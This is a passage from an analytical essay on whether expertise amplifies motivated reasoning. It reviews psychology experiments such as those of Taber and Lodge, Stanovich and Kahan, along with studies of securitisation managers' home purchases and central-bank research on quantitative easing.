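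Selective stopping can do a lot of damage even when every single step is honest. Suppose the chemical is dangerous, but any one reasonable analysis has a 20% chance of missing the danger. If the chemist does one analysis and accepts the answer, she gets false reassurance one time in five. If she knows *n* analyses and keeps trying them until one reassures her, her chance of false reassurance is

1 − 0.8ⁿ

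That is 36% for a novice who knows two analyses, 67% for someone who knows five and 89% for an expert who knows ten. These figures assume that the analyses go wrong independently. Analyses of the same data tend to agree, so the true figures would be lower, but they would still rise with the number of analyses a person knows.

Finally, the chemist could choose convenient assumptions. Kunda describes an experiment in which people estimated how likely a particular car was to be green. The experimenters told them how common green cars were, which people usually ignore in such estimates. But people who answered as if they were the lawyer for the green car company did use this information, and gave much lower estimates when green cars were rare. The rule they applied was correct, and they seem to have remembered it because it helped their client. Kunda warned that they may just have thought harder,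 since the experiment could not show whether they would also have used the rule when it hurt the client. The chemist has similar freedom in deciding whether to assume a threshold dose, as do researchers in choosing among statistical models.

### Politically knowledgeable students

Taber and Lodge (2006) were the first of these experimenters to test directly whether better-informed people are more biased, in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*. They ran two experiments with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University in New York. The students rated four arguments for and four against gun control or affirmative action, all taken from real campaign groups. Taber and Lodge repeatedly instructed them to set their feelings aside and be fair. The students also answered 17 general questions about politics, such as what share of Congress must vote to override a presidential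 veto.

Taber and Lodge then calculated how strongly students' ratings depended on their prior attitudes. In the table below, 0 means that attitudes made no difference to the ratings, and 1 would mean that going from complete opposition to complete support moved the ratings from one end of the scale to the other.

| Effect of prior attitude on ratings | Least knowledgeable third | Most knowledgeable third |
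|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action, first experiment | −0.23 | 0.67 |
| Gun control, first experiment | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Affirmative action, second experiment | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Gun control, second experiment | 0.10 | 0.48 |

The most knowledgeable students were more biased than the least knowledgeable in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, on gun control in the first experiment, the two groups were equally biased. The interaction was statistically significant for affirmative action in both experiments and marginal for gun control in the second. Each figure in the table comes from only 17 to 24 students.

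Knowledgeable students also spent longer on arguments they disagreed with and wrote down more objections to them. When they chose arguments to read from a board that showed only the sources, they picked like-minded groups 70% to 75% of the time. Knowledgeable opponents of gun control, for example, typically read six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

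This is real evidence for amplification, but it has weaknesses. The arguments had no correct rating, so a knowledgeable student who rated an opposing argument as weak may have known a good reason to do so. Dan Kahan's later experiments tried to avoid this problem. Taber and Lodge also had some sympathy for the view that people should give their own carefully formed opinions a lot of weight. Finally, their test measured general political knowledge, not reasoning ability or expertise in gun policy, whereas the chemist is an expert in the subject she is judging.

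Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, warned in his 2007 essay "Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People" that someone who learns about biases may use the knowledge mainly to dismiss people they disagree with. He recalled telling his mother that when experts say they are 99% confident, they are right only about 70% of the time, then hastily adding that she should be as sceptical of herself as of experts she disagreed with. The essay states the amplification idea informally and relies on Taber and Lodge's experiments for support, so it should not count as separate evidence.

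### Is reasoning for arguing or for thinking?

In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) offered an evolutionary explanation for one-sided reasoning. People depend heavily on what others tell them, so they need to avoid being misled. A speaker whom nobody trusts can still persuade listeners by giving reasons they can check. Mercier and Sperber argued that reasoning evolved mainly for this exchange. A speaker needs arguments for her own side to persuade others, so on their theory it is normal for her to look for those and neglect the rest. They also cited evidence that people who reason about their intuitions tend to justify them rather than correct them.

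The theory explains why people in general argue one-sidedly, but it doesn't by itself predict that better reasoners will be more one-sided. It also implies that listeners have an equally strong interest in spotting bad arguments. The psychologist Jonathan Evans accepted that people often make up arguments for what they already feel, but replied in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing* (2011) that even if reasoning evolved for argument, people came to use it for reflection and for decisions with serious consequences.

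If Evans is right, skill can also expose a person's own errors. The chemist who knows ten ways to analyse her data should know that trying all ten will usually produce a reassuring answer by chance, and she can allow for that. Someone who habitually checks her first answers may notice that she has questioned only the bad news.

Kunda's review partly supports this. People who know in advance that they will have to justify their judgments show less of several common biases. Being told this after they have seen the evidence does not help, apparently because they have already interpreted it. Kunda added that wanting to be accurate helps only people who have a better method available and recognize that it is better. Skill should therefore reduce bias in people who want the truth, even if it increases bias in people who want a particular answer, and an industry insider probably wants both.

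Experiments on persuasion show how the two wishes can combine. Students read arguments for an unpopular policy, such as higher tuition fees. Those who expected the policy to affect them found strong arguments more convincing, and weak ones less convincing, than the other students did. Having a stake made them better at telling strong arguments from weak ones, even when the strong ones supported something they opposed. But as Kunda pointed out, the experimenters could not rule out that these students were also biased, because they did not compare them with people who wanted the policy.

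### A formal model

The economist Michael Thaler has a model that shows exactly where a wish enters a judgment. Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, starts from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, and adds one term:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log likelihood ratio + motive term

The odds of danger are the probability that the product is dangerous divided by the probability that it is safe. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence would be if the product were dangerous than if it were safe. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the motive acts like a piece of evidence that the person has not received.

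Suppose the chemist starts with even odds and sees evidence that favours danger by 4 to 1.

| Motive | Log-odds of danger | Odds | Belief that the product is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 + 1.39 + 0 = 1.39 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Halves the odds | 0 + 1.39 − 0.69 = 0.69 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Twice as strong | 0 + 1.39 − 1.39 = 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Amplification means that motive distorts judgment more as skill grows. If the evidence alone puts the odds of danger at 4 to 1, and wishful thinking halves those odds for a novice but quarters them for an expert, the novice ends up 67% sure of the danger and the expert only 50% sure. If skill has no effect on the distortion, both end up 67% sure.

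Thaler's motive term is the product of two factors: how much more attractive one answer is than the other, and how susceptible the person is to that attraction. A veteran's larger stake belongs in the first factor, and only a difference in the second would mean that skill amplifies bias. But we can infer only the product from a person's final belief, not either factor alone.

A researcher who looks only at the final belief can also miss a simple misreading of the evidence. A novice who took the 4 to 1 evidence for 2 to 1, and whose wishful thinking then halved the odds of danger, would end up at 50%, just like the biased expert. To tell them apart, the researcher could show both people equally strong evidence that the product is *safe*. The novice would then put the chance of danger at 20%, and the expert at about 6%. A test of amplification therefore needs both welcome and unwelcome evidence.

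In his own experiment, Thaler removed the evidence so that only the motive remained. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions on topics such as crime and climate change, giving a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. A source that was either always right or always wrong then told them either that the true answer was higher than their number or that it was lower. Since they had just called both directions equally likely, the message gave them no reason to trust or distrust the source. But they rated the source 9 percentage points more likely to be truthful when the message suited their political party. If the ratings centred on 50%, a motive term that multiplied or divided the odds by about 1.2 would produce this gap. That is much weaker than the halving in the chemist's example.

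The effect was larger for stronger partisans, as one would expect if they cared more about the answer. This shows that motives can bias judgment when there is nothing to reason about, but not that motives bias skilled reasoners more.

### Intelligence and one-sided reasoning

The psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak spent years looking for a link between intelligence and "myside bias", the tendency to judge and produce evidence in favour of one's existing opinions. Their 2013 review of this work, *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, found that the size of the bias had very little relation to intelligence.

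In *Associations between myside bias on an informal reasoning task* (2003), Toplak and Stanovich ran an experiment similar to Perkins's, asking 112 undergraduates to argue both for and against their own position on three issues. The students gave more arguments for their own side, but the more intelligent ones were no more or less one-sided than the rest. Students further into their degrees were somewhat less one-sided, even after the researchers controlled for age and ability. The result may differ from Perkins's because these students knew they had to argue both sides.

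Stanovich and West also tested people with a personal reason to prefer one answer, in *Natural myside bias is independent of cognitive ability* (2007). For example, they compared how smokers and non-smokers judged a claim about the dangers of second-hand smoke. Across eight comparisons and more than 1,400 students, the gap in judgment between people with opposite interests was about as large at high ability as at low ability. In a 2008 study, they asked American students about banning a car that was dangerous to other drivers. The students were more willing to ban a German car from American roads than an American car from German roads, and intelligence made little difference to this bias.

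These results fit "no protection" much better than amplification. The more able students still had the bias, but it didn't grow with intelligence, so *d*, the interaction between skill and welcome evidence, was close to zero. With this many students, a large interaction would probably have shown up. One limitation is that nearly all the participants were at university, as the research group noted in the BPS's *What intelligence tests miss*. University students differ less in ability than the general population, which makes any relationship with ability harder to see. But many professionals in an industry are also similar in ability, so this limitation matters less for the chemist and her colleagues.

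The results don't necessarily contradict Taber and Lodge, who measured political knowledge rather than intelligence. Knowledge might amplify bias by supplying counterarguments, even if intelligence does not. The chemist has both, and the evidence on knowledge is more worrying than the evidence on intelligence, but also weaker.

There is also little sign that some people are generally more prone to myside bias than others. *The Elusive Search for Individual Differences in Myside Thinking* (2022) reports that people who are very one-sided about one issue are often not one-sided about another. In Thaler's terms, how much a person cares about the particular answer may matter most. A toxicologist who is fair-minded about gun control could still be badly biased about her own product.

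### The bias blind spot

Jonah Lehrer reported a 2012 paper by West, Meserve and Stanovich as showing why smart people are stupid. In the first of its two studies, 482 undergraduates read descriptions of common thinking errors, such as judging a decision by how it turned out, and rated how prone they and the average student were to each. Most rated the average student as more prone. The gap between the two ratings was, if anything, slightly larger for students with higher ability.

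West and his colleagues measured what students believed about their own errors. The more able students do make fewer of many of these errors, so when such a student rates herself as less prone than average, she may be right. A larger gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean a larger bias towards a welcome conclusion. The finding shows only that intelligence doesn't protect people by making them more suspicious of their own reasoning.

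Recognizing one's own biases may not help much either. In the same paper, students who considered themselves at least as biased as others were no better at avoiding the errors than students who considered themselves less biased.

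## Insiders in finance and central banking, 2004 to 2023

In the shuttle and Exxon cases, nobody could tell whether the NASA managers or Lee Raymond believed what they said. The American housing boom of the 2000s offers better evidence of what insiders believe, because the people who sold risky mortgages to investors also had to decide whether to buy houses themselves.

House prices in 20 large American cities doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Banks helped drive the boom through securitisation, bundling mortgages and selling investors a share of the repayments. After the crash, many people suspected that the bankers had expected it and sold the securities anyway. In emails uncovered by lawsuits, some bankers had called the securities garbage.

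### Securitisation managers' own homes

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this suspicion with property records. They drew 400 people from the registration list for the securitisation industry's largest conference in early 2006. Most were vice presidents or managing directors, senior enough to make important decisions but still involved in pricing the mortgages.

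A bonus can reward a manager for selling bad mortgages, but it gives her no reason to overpay for her own house. If she expected a crash, she should have sold her home beforehand, or at least put off buying another. Home purchases and sales are also better evidence of what people believe than shares in their employer, which they may keep out of loyalty. Employees' shareholdings in AI companies are hard to interpret for the same reason.

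Cheng and colleagues compared the managers with two groups of 400 people who had no special knowledge of housing. One group was stock analysts who covered large companies other than homebuilders. They worked for firms similar to the managers' and also had rising incomes. The other group was lawyers who did not specialise in real estate, matched to the managers by age and location.

| Per 100 homeowners | Managers | Analysts | Lawyers |
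|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a second or more expensive home, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Bought a second or more expensive home, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Bought a second or more expensive home, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

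The managers sold less often than the analysts in all three years and bought more than the analysts and the lawyers every year, so they neither got out before the crash nor acted cautiously. The difference in buying was clearest in 2005, near the peak. After adjusting for age and for owning several homes, the managers made 6.8 more purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts, a statistically significant difference. They made 3.7 more than the lawyers, which was not statistically significant.

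Cheng and colleagues also compared each person's return on housing from 2000 to 2010 with the return from keeping the homes they owned at the start. Trading lowered the managers' return by 3.8 percentage points, and the analysts' and lawyers' returns by 2.0 points each. After adjusting for age, the managers did 2.7 points worse than the analysts, a statistically significant difference, and 1.8 points worse than the lawyers, which was not statistically significant.

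Managers who secretly expected a crash would have had to ignore that expectation when spending their own money. Sincere error is a simpler explanation. Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the managers had arranged for their lenders to bear the risk, and found little sign of it. The managers typically borrowed about 80% of the price, like everyone else, and did not favour states where lenders have trouble recovering money from borrowers who default.

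### What else could explain the purchases

The emails about garbage are compatible with the managers' home purchases. The managers may have deceived investors about loans they knew were bad and still believed, sincerely but wrongly, that house prices in general would hold up. They were not subprime borrowers (people with poor credit), so their own purchases are little evidence of what they thought of subprime loans.

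Bonuses are another possible explanation, since people with more money buy bigger houses. Among people whose incomes appeared in mortgage records, the managers' average income rose by 37% between 2000–2003 and 2004–2006, and the analysts' by 16%. But a manager who foresaw a crash should also have foreseen that her bonuses would stop, and spent less relative to her income. Instead, the average price the managers paid rose from 3.2 to 3.4 times their income, though the income figures are rough. Some managers may also have bet against housing in ways that property records don't capture, but such bets were difficult and expensive to make.

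The managers' error, though sincere, was not necessarily motivated. They may have relied on models fitted to decades in which American house prices had never fallen everywhere at once, in which case the error came from their data rather than from wishful thinking. Cheng and colleagues accepted that even someone who used all the available information rationally might have missed the bubble.

Two comparisons offer weak evidence of motivated reasoning. The 161 managers who worked for issuers of mortgage securities did 6.0 points worse in their housing trades than the 239 who worked for investors. Both groups knew the market, but the issuers' business depended more directly on the boom continuing. Managers' home buying also exceeded analysts' by far more in Southern California, where the bubble was larger, than in New York. Wishful thinking would produce both patterns, but so would selection,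 if people who were optimistic about housing were drawn to jobs selling mortgages. The Southern California comparison also includes only 52 people.

On any of these accounts, the managers' expertise did not protect them. Their job was to understand mortgages, yet they did no better with their own homes than lawyers with no special knowledge of mortgages. It is harder to say whether their expertise made things worse, because they had both more knowledge than the analysts and more to lose from a crash.

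### The real estate lawyers

In a preliminary draft of their study, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) compared 207 securitisation managers with 81 real estate lawyers and 425 other lawyers. The real estate lawyers knew the housing market but did not trade in it professionally, so including them might have helped separate the effect of knowing the market from the effect of having a stake in it.

From 2004 to 2010, the real estate lawyers' housing trades did 2.6 points better than the managers' and 2.3 points better than the other lawyers', and neither gap looks like chance. Knowledge seems to have helped people who had less at stake, although real estate lawyers also earn more when the market is busy. Cheng and colleagues concluded that bad luck alone did not explain the managers' mistake, because some people could see enough to be careful.

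The result was fragile. The two groups of lawyers differed most in how often they bought a first home. In 2004 and 2005, about 23 of the real estate lawyers did not own a home, and none of them bought one. About five would have bought one over the two years if they had bought at the other lawyers' rates. The two groups bought second homes and sold homes at similar rates.

The comparison no longer appears in the main text of the 2014 article, where the only lawyers are those outside real estate. The article also gives little weight to first homes, because people tend to buy one when they reach a certain stage of life, whatever they think of prices. That is a good reason to distrust first-home purchases, the measure on which the real estate lawyers had stood out most. Without those lawyers, the article has no informed group with a smaller stake, which weakens its conclusion about bad luck.

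Even the draft could not have measured *d*, the interaction between skill and welcome evidence, because it had no group with a large stake and little knowledge. It included managers, who had knowledge and a large stake, real estate lawyers, who had knowledge and a smaller stake, and people with neither. The computer technicians at a mortgage bank could have been the missing group. If they had bought houses as eagerly as the managers, expertise could not explain the managers' optimism.

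### Bénabou's model of groupthink

If the managers were sincere, many well-informed people in one industry made the same mistake. The economist Roland Bénabou offered an explanation in a 2013 paper on groupthink, which Cheng and colleagues cite as one way that Wall Street's beliefs may have become distorted. His model assumes that people enjoy looking forward to good outcomes and suffer from dreading bad ones.

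In a simplified version, a group of colleagues has invested in a joint project and receives bad news about it. Each of them can accept the news and stop investing, or explain it away and carry on. They live with the belief they chose until the losses arrive, and then everyone bears part of the damage done by those who carried on.

Explaining the news away has two benefits. The person keeps the pleasure of expecting a gain, *H*, and avoids dreading the losses that her colleagues are about to cause. It also has a cost, because she keeps investing and adds to her own losses. Suppose she would lose *L* if everyone carried on, and a share *m* of that would come from her own investing. If a share *k* of her colleagues are in denial, and she gives feelings about the future a weight of *s* relative to the outcome itself, then

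gain from denial = *sH* + *s*(1 − *m*)*Lk* − *mL*

Suppose that *H* is $10,000, *L* is $100,000, *m* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.5. The pleasure of hope is worth $5,000 to her, and her own extra investing costs her $20,000. If all her colleagues face the facts, denial leaves her $15,000 worse off, so she faces the facts too. If they are all in denial, she can expect to lose $80,000 whatever she does. Not having to dread this loss is worth $40,000 to her, so denial leaves her $25,000 better off. Denial becomes the better choice for her when more than three-eighths of her colleagues are in denial.

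Identical groups can end up either realistic or deluded, depending on what most of their members believe. Bénabou called this "mutually assured delusion". It requires that colleagues' denial hurts each member, which makes the truth harder for her to face. If a project were merely mediocre, and her colleagues' misplaced enthusiasm still earned her something, their denial would make the truth easier to face, and denial would not spread.

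The chemist from the opening example could be in the same position. If her colleagues keep a dangerous product on the market, the lawsuits may destroy the company and her pension whatever she does. The more certain that loss looks, the more she gains from believing the product is safe.

The model may also explain why the managers made the same mistake with their own homes. A person who loses money on her own house does so because of her own decision, so denial can only hurt her there. But few people can believe at work that house prices will hold and doubt it while house-hunting. A belief that is comfortable at work could therefore be worth keeping even if it leads to an expensive mistake with one's own house.

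One of Cheng and colleagues' results fits this account. Managers at the firms whose shares did worst in the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers and Countrywide, did 6.7 points worse in their own housing trades than managers at the firms whose shares did best. Shared delusion could explain both the firms' losses and the managers'. But collapsing firms also laid people off, and people who have just lost their jobs may have to sell their houses at a bad time.

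Skill has no special role in Bénabou's model. The full version includes a term for how hard it is to explain bad news away, and skill would amplify denial if skilled people found this easier. But Bénabou did not assume that they do, and the housing data cannot show it.

### Central bankers judging their own policy

Central banks are a useful comparison because they employ economists who measure the effects of their employer's decisions. After the 2008 financial crisis, many central banks turned to quantitative easing (QE), buying large quantities of bonds to lower interest rates and support the economy. The danger is more that these economists will overrate their employer's policy than that they will overlook a hazard.

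Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2021), in *Fifty shades of QE*, collected 54 papers on what quantitative easing did to output or prices in the United States, the United Kingdom and the euro area. They recorded each paper's main estimate and where its authors worked. The table gives the estimated effect at its peak.

| | At least one central bank author | Academics only |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in output, average | 1.75% | 1.00% |
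| Rise in output, median | 1.53% | 1.00% |
| Rise in prices, average | 1.79% | 0.54% |
| Rise in prices, median | 1.17% | 0.40% |

A higher price level counts as success here, because the banks were trying to prevent inflation from falling too low. Central bankers also used more positive language to describe their results. Every central bank paper that assessed statistical significance reported a significant effect on output, compared with half of academic papers.

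The gap between central bank and academic papers remained after adjusting for programme size. For each 1% of GDP spent on bonds, the estimated rise in output was 0.28% in papers with a central bank author and 0.11% in academic papers. Adjusting for the type of economic model made little difference to the gap. The two groups also published in journals of similar standing.

Nobody knows the true effect of QE, so the gap between central bankers' and academics' estimates doesn't show which group was wrong. Academics are under pressure too, though mostly to find *large* effects, since journals prefer them. Central bankers may know more about the policy. Selection may also explain the gap, if economists who believe in government intervention are more likely to join central banks.

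### Promotion and the Bundesbank

Fabo and colleagues looked for signs that employers influenced the findings. They traced the careers of central bank authors and scored their job titles on a six-step scale, from researcher to director and above. Moving from economist to senior economist, for example, is one step. Authors whose estimates of the effect on output were one standard deviation larger rose about 0.6 of a step more at their next job change.

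The link between estimating larger effects on output and being promoted is suggestive but weak. It comes from 33 cases, in which 19 authors were promoted, 4 were demoted and 10 stayed at the same rank. Estimates of effects on inflation showed no such link, and the link for output was no longer significant when Fabo and colleagues added authors with no recorded job change. Talent might also explain both the larger estimates and the promotions.

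The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, allows a sharper test. Its economists had similar expertise to those at other central banks, but its leaders publicly opposed QE while other central banks' leaders supported it. Papers with Bundesbank authors estimated QE's peak effect on output at 0.88 points below the academics' figure. The estimates were 0.44 points above that figure in papers from other euro-area central banks and 0.69 points above it in papers from central banks elsewhere.

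If expertise alone led central bankers to rate QE highly, Bundesbank economists should have rated it highly too. But only two Bundesbank papers estimated its effect on output, and the Bundesbank's estimates of its effect on prices were higher than the academics'. Fabo and colleagues replied that German critics of QE feared the inflation it could cause. That is plausible, but with so few papers, one could find an explanation for almost any pattern.

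These findings could arise without self-deception. Fabo and colleagues surveyed central banks about their research, and 24 replied. At 16 of them, the head of research had to approve every paper before release, and at nine, management reviewed every draft. An economist could find that QE did little and have her paper delayed, or expect this and choose another topic. Either would make the published papers more favourable to QE than the economists' own beliefs. Unlike the study of managers' homes, a comparison of published estimates cannot separate what insiders believe from what they are free to say.

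### The dispute over outliers

Martin Weale and Tomasz Wieladek objected in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited* that a few extreme papers had too much influence on Fabo and colleagues' results. Fabo and colleagues had used ordinary regression, which gives four times the weight to an estimate twice as far from the rest. Weale and Wieladek showed that many of the errors did not follow the bell curve that the usual significance tests assume. When they used methods that give extreme estimates less weight, some of the gaps between central bankers and academics were no longer statistically significant.

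Weale and Wieladek had a stake in the question, because Weale had served on the Bank of England committee that sets interest rates and one of the central bank papers in the sample was theirs. The objection is still fair. Comparing medians, which extreme values barely affect, shrinks the gap in output from 0.75 to 0.53 points and the gap in prices from 1.25 to 0.77. But with about 50 papers, a real difference of that size could easily fail a significance test.

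In a 2023 reply, also titled *Fifty Shades of QE*, Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues examined the extreme papers and found no reason to give them less weight. The five that reported the largest effects on output had all appeared in good journals and averaged well over 200 citations. Central banks had used them to explain their policies to the public. Fabo and colleagues also analysed how the gap varies from low to high estimates, which they said supported the original result.

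Publication in good journals is a weaker defence than it looks, because the 2021 paper found that papers reporting larger effects on output were more likely to be published. The argument from influence is stronger, because the outliers are important for judging whether the research that central banks relied on was more favourable to QE. They should get less weight in judging whether a typical central bank economist is more favourable.

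In a smaller dispute over the data, readers suggested several corrections, which together reduced the estimated gap in output between papers written wholly by central bankers and those written wholly by academics from 0.72 to 0.63 points. Fabo and colleagues reported the corrected results but kept their original data as the main version, partly because everyone who had emailed them a correction was a current or former central banker or a policy economist, so the errors people chose to report might be one-sided. Edwards and Smith had seen such selective checking in students who read arguments they disliked.

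### Seniority and expertise

Fabo and colleagues also tested whether the gap between central bankers and academics grew with seniority, measured by the rank of a paper's most senior author. Their test resembles the equation for amplification, with employer in place of welcome evidence and seniority in place of skill. The interaction between employer and seniority was positive for all 12 outcomes, including estimated effects and their statistical significance. It was clearly significant for one outcome and marginally significant for six others.

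Central bankers on teams of average seniority put the peak effect on output 0.6 points higher than academics did. The gap was about 1.6 points when the most senior author ranked one standard deviation higher. Fabo and colleagues took this to mean that senior central bankers faced stronger career pressures. The link between large estimates and promotion was also stronger among senior staff.

Rank is a poor measure of expertise, so the larger gap among senior authors is not good evidence that expertise amplifies bias. The top rank on the central bank scale includes directors and deputy governors, who may do less statistical work than their junior co-authors. They also have more to lose, since they may have helped design QE or defended it in public, and may need the support of the bank's leaders for promotion. If stakes drive bias, one would expect a larger gap among senior authors even if expertise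 has no effect.

The result also depends on how rank is measured. When Fabo and colleagues used the average rank of all the authors rather than the highest, the interaction for output fell from 0.96 to 0.22 points, and none of the 12 interactions was significant. If expertise widened the gap, a team of experienced people should show it at least as clearly as a team with one senior member. The result fits better with the influence of a single powerful co-author, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule much out.

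Senior academics also widened the gap, by reporting smaller effects than junior ones. For each standard deviation of rank, central bankers' estimates of the effect on output were about 0.4 points higher, while academics' were about 0.5 points lower. For prices, senior and junior central bankers gave nearly the same estimates, so almost all of the widening came from the academics. Whether this is amplification depends on who was right. If QE did little, the senior academics were closer to the truth and the senior central bankers were no closer than their juniors. If it worked well, the academics were the ones whose error grew with rank.

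Fabo and colleagues' published dataset also lists the authors' average years since their last degree. Anyone could repeat the test with experience in place of rank, which would remove job titles from the measure. But more experienced authors also tend to have a larger stake, and 54 papers are probably too few to separate the effect of experience from that of stake.

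## The experiments that found amplification, 2012 to 2017

Experiments on the general public can separate the effect of cognitive skill from the effect of having a stake in an industry more easily than studies of insiders can. Between 2012 and 2017, Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, published three studies, two of them with colleagues, that became the best-known evidence that cognitive skill amplifies motivated reasoning.

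### Two explanations for disputes over risk

Kahan wanted to know why Americans keep arguing over factual questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime, despite plenty of evidence. A common answer, which he and his colleagues called the "science comprehension thesis", is that the public doesn't understand the evidence because most people know little science and rely on quick intuitions. If that is the problem, people who know more and reason better should disagree less, whatever their politics.

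Kahan's own explanation was identity-protective cognition, his name for motivated reasoning that defends the beliefs of one's social group. On a few questions, a person's opinion shows which group they belong to, and taking the other side's view risks losing the trust of friends and colleagues. People therefore interpret the evidence to fit their group's view without noticing that they do. Knowledge and reasoning skill help them do this, so the best reasoners on opposing sides should disagree most.

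These predictions leave out a third possibility, that skilled people are as loyal to their group as everyone else but no better at defending its beliefs. The gap between groups would then be the same at every level of skill. This result, "no protection", would count against the science comprehension thesis just as amplification would. Identity-protective cognition leads to amplification only if skill helps people defend their group's view.

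Kahan also expected the effect to be rare. Americans don't divide along political lines over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, or over radiation from mobile phones. He expected people with more scientific understanding to judge such questions better.

### Science literacy and climate change

*The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 1,540 American adults, who rated the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. They also answered eight basic science questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and 14 numeracy problems. Kahan and colleagues combined the science and numeracy answers into a single score.

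The researchers sorted people by values rather than by party. "Hierarchical individualists" respect traditional social ranks and dislike government interference, while "egalitarian communitarians" want less inequality and more collective action. On average, hierarchical individualists rated the risk from climate change at 3.2, and egalitarian communitarians rated it at 7.4.

People who scored higher on science literacy or numeracy were very slightly less worried about the climate (correlations of −0.05 and −0.09). If ignorance explained low concern, they should have been more worried. The trend depended on people's cultural outlook. Egalitarian communitarians with higher scores were a little more worried (0.08), while hierarchical individualists with higher scores were a little less worried (−0.12). The table shows the gap between the two groups implied by the published regression, at one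 standard deviation below and above the average score.

| Gap in perceived risk, on the 0 to 10 scale | Low scorers | High scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 4.7 points | 5.6 points |
| Nuclear power | 1.5 points | 2.6 points |

The gap over climate change was only about a fifth wider among high scorers, and the result was only just statistically significant. The regression explained 30% of the variation in climate concern, and 31% when the effect of values was allowed to vary with the score. Most of the disagreement was already present among people who knew little science.

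On nuclear power, high scorers in both groups were less worried than low scorers, and the difference was larger among hierarchical individualists. If the public overrates the danger of nuclear power, the high scorers were closer to the truth even though they disagreed more with each other. A wider gap between groups therefore doesn't necessarily mean larger errors.

### Cognitive reflection

A survey can't show why the gap widens. Kahan wrote on his Cultural Cognition Project website that his next study was an experimental follow-up to test his interpretation. In *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, Kahan (2013) gave 1,750 American adults the three-question reflection test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem. He then asked them to rate, from 1 to 6, how much they agreed that the test was good evidence of how reflective and open-minded someone is.

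Before participants answered, Kahan told some of them, chosen at random, that people who accept climate change had scored higher in a recent study, which would imply that sceptics are less open-minded. He told others that the sceptics had scored higher. He told the rest nothing about climate change.

Participants who heard nothing about the climate rated the test at about 3.0, whether they were on the left or the right. Among those told that sceptics scored lower, the left rated it 3.5 and the right 2.4. Among those told that believers scored lower, the left rated it 2.6 and the right 3.1. Each side rated the test higher when it made the other side look bad, and the bias was about equally strong on both sides.

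The more reflective participants were clearly more biased in only one of these two conditions. Among people told that believers scored lower, the partisan gap in calling the test valid was 28 percentage points larger for those who had answered two questions correctly than for those who had answered none (margin of error of 19 points). Among people told that sceptics scored lower, the gap was 8 points larger, which could easily be chance.

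Kahan suggested that less reflective people had not seen what the evidence implied. Americans often hear that climate sceptics are closed-minded, but the charge that people who accept climate change are closed-minded is unfamiliar, and his wording was dense. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the amplification less alarming, because people can't be biased against evidence they don't realise is unwelcome. The low scorers may have been just as prone to bias. At a chemical company, a toxicologist might see at once that an obscure enzyme result threatens a product, while a salesman would not. The toxicologist would then show more bias, but only until somebody explained the result to the salesman.

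Psychologists still dispute what the reflection test measures, so the question about the test also had no agreed answer. Someone who is already sure that sceptics are closed-minded has some reason to doubt a test of open-mindedness on which sceptics do well. That doubt would come from what the person already believes rather than from what they wish were true. Kahan himself warned that directly measuring people's willingness to revise their beliefs might give a different result.

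### The skin cream and the gun ban

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, used a problem with a correct answer. Kahan and colleagues first circulated the paper in 2013, and it became the most famous of the three, though several later attempts to repeat the result failed. They gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question numeracy test and one small table to interpret. In one version the table showed what happened to patients who did or didn't use a new skin cream. The web exercise *Conditional probability experiment* reproduces the figures:

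| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 74.8% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 83.6% |

Participants saw only the counts, not the percentages in the last column. They had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or more likely to get worse than people who didn't.

The correct method is to compare rates, which shows that patients who used the cream were less likely to get better. Of the 298 users, 223 got better (74.8%), compared with 107 of the 128 non-users (83.6%). Two shortcuts wrongly suggest that the cream works. One is to compare the users who got better with those who got worse (223 against 75), which ignores the patients who recovered without the cream. The other is to compare the number of users and non-users who got better (223 against 107), which ignores that there were more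 than twice as many users.

Other participants saw the same numbers presented as results for cities that had or hadn't banned people from carrying concealed handguns. When the columns were labeled "decrease in crime" and "increase in crime", crime rose in 25.2% of the cities with a ban and 16.4% of those without one, so the correct answer was that cities with a ban were more likely to see crime rise. The shortcuts lead to the wrong answer, that the ban works. Swapping the column headings reversed both answers. Kahan and colleagues randomly assigned each person a version.

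Fifty-nine percent of participants got the problem wrong. When the problem was about the skin cream, numeracy helped people of all political views, and about 75% of the top tenth on the numeracy test answered correctly. When it was about the gun ban, only 57% of the top tenth did. The next table shows the accuracy that the published regression implies for people who answered three (low) and seven (high) numeracy questions correctly.

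| Who answered, and what the gun table showed | Low numeracy | High numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| *Welcome:* liberal Democrats, less crime with a ban | 40% | 72% |
| *Welcome:* conservative Republicans, more crime with a ban | 63% | 86% |
| *Unwelcome:* liberal Democrats, more crime with a ban | 35% | 46% |
| *Unwelcome:* conservative Republicans, less crime with a ban | 19% | 20% |

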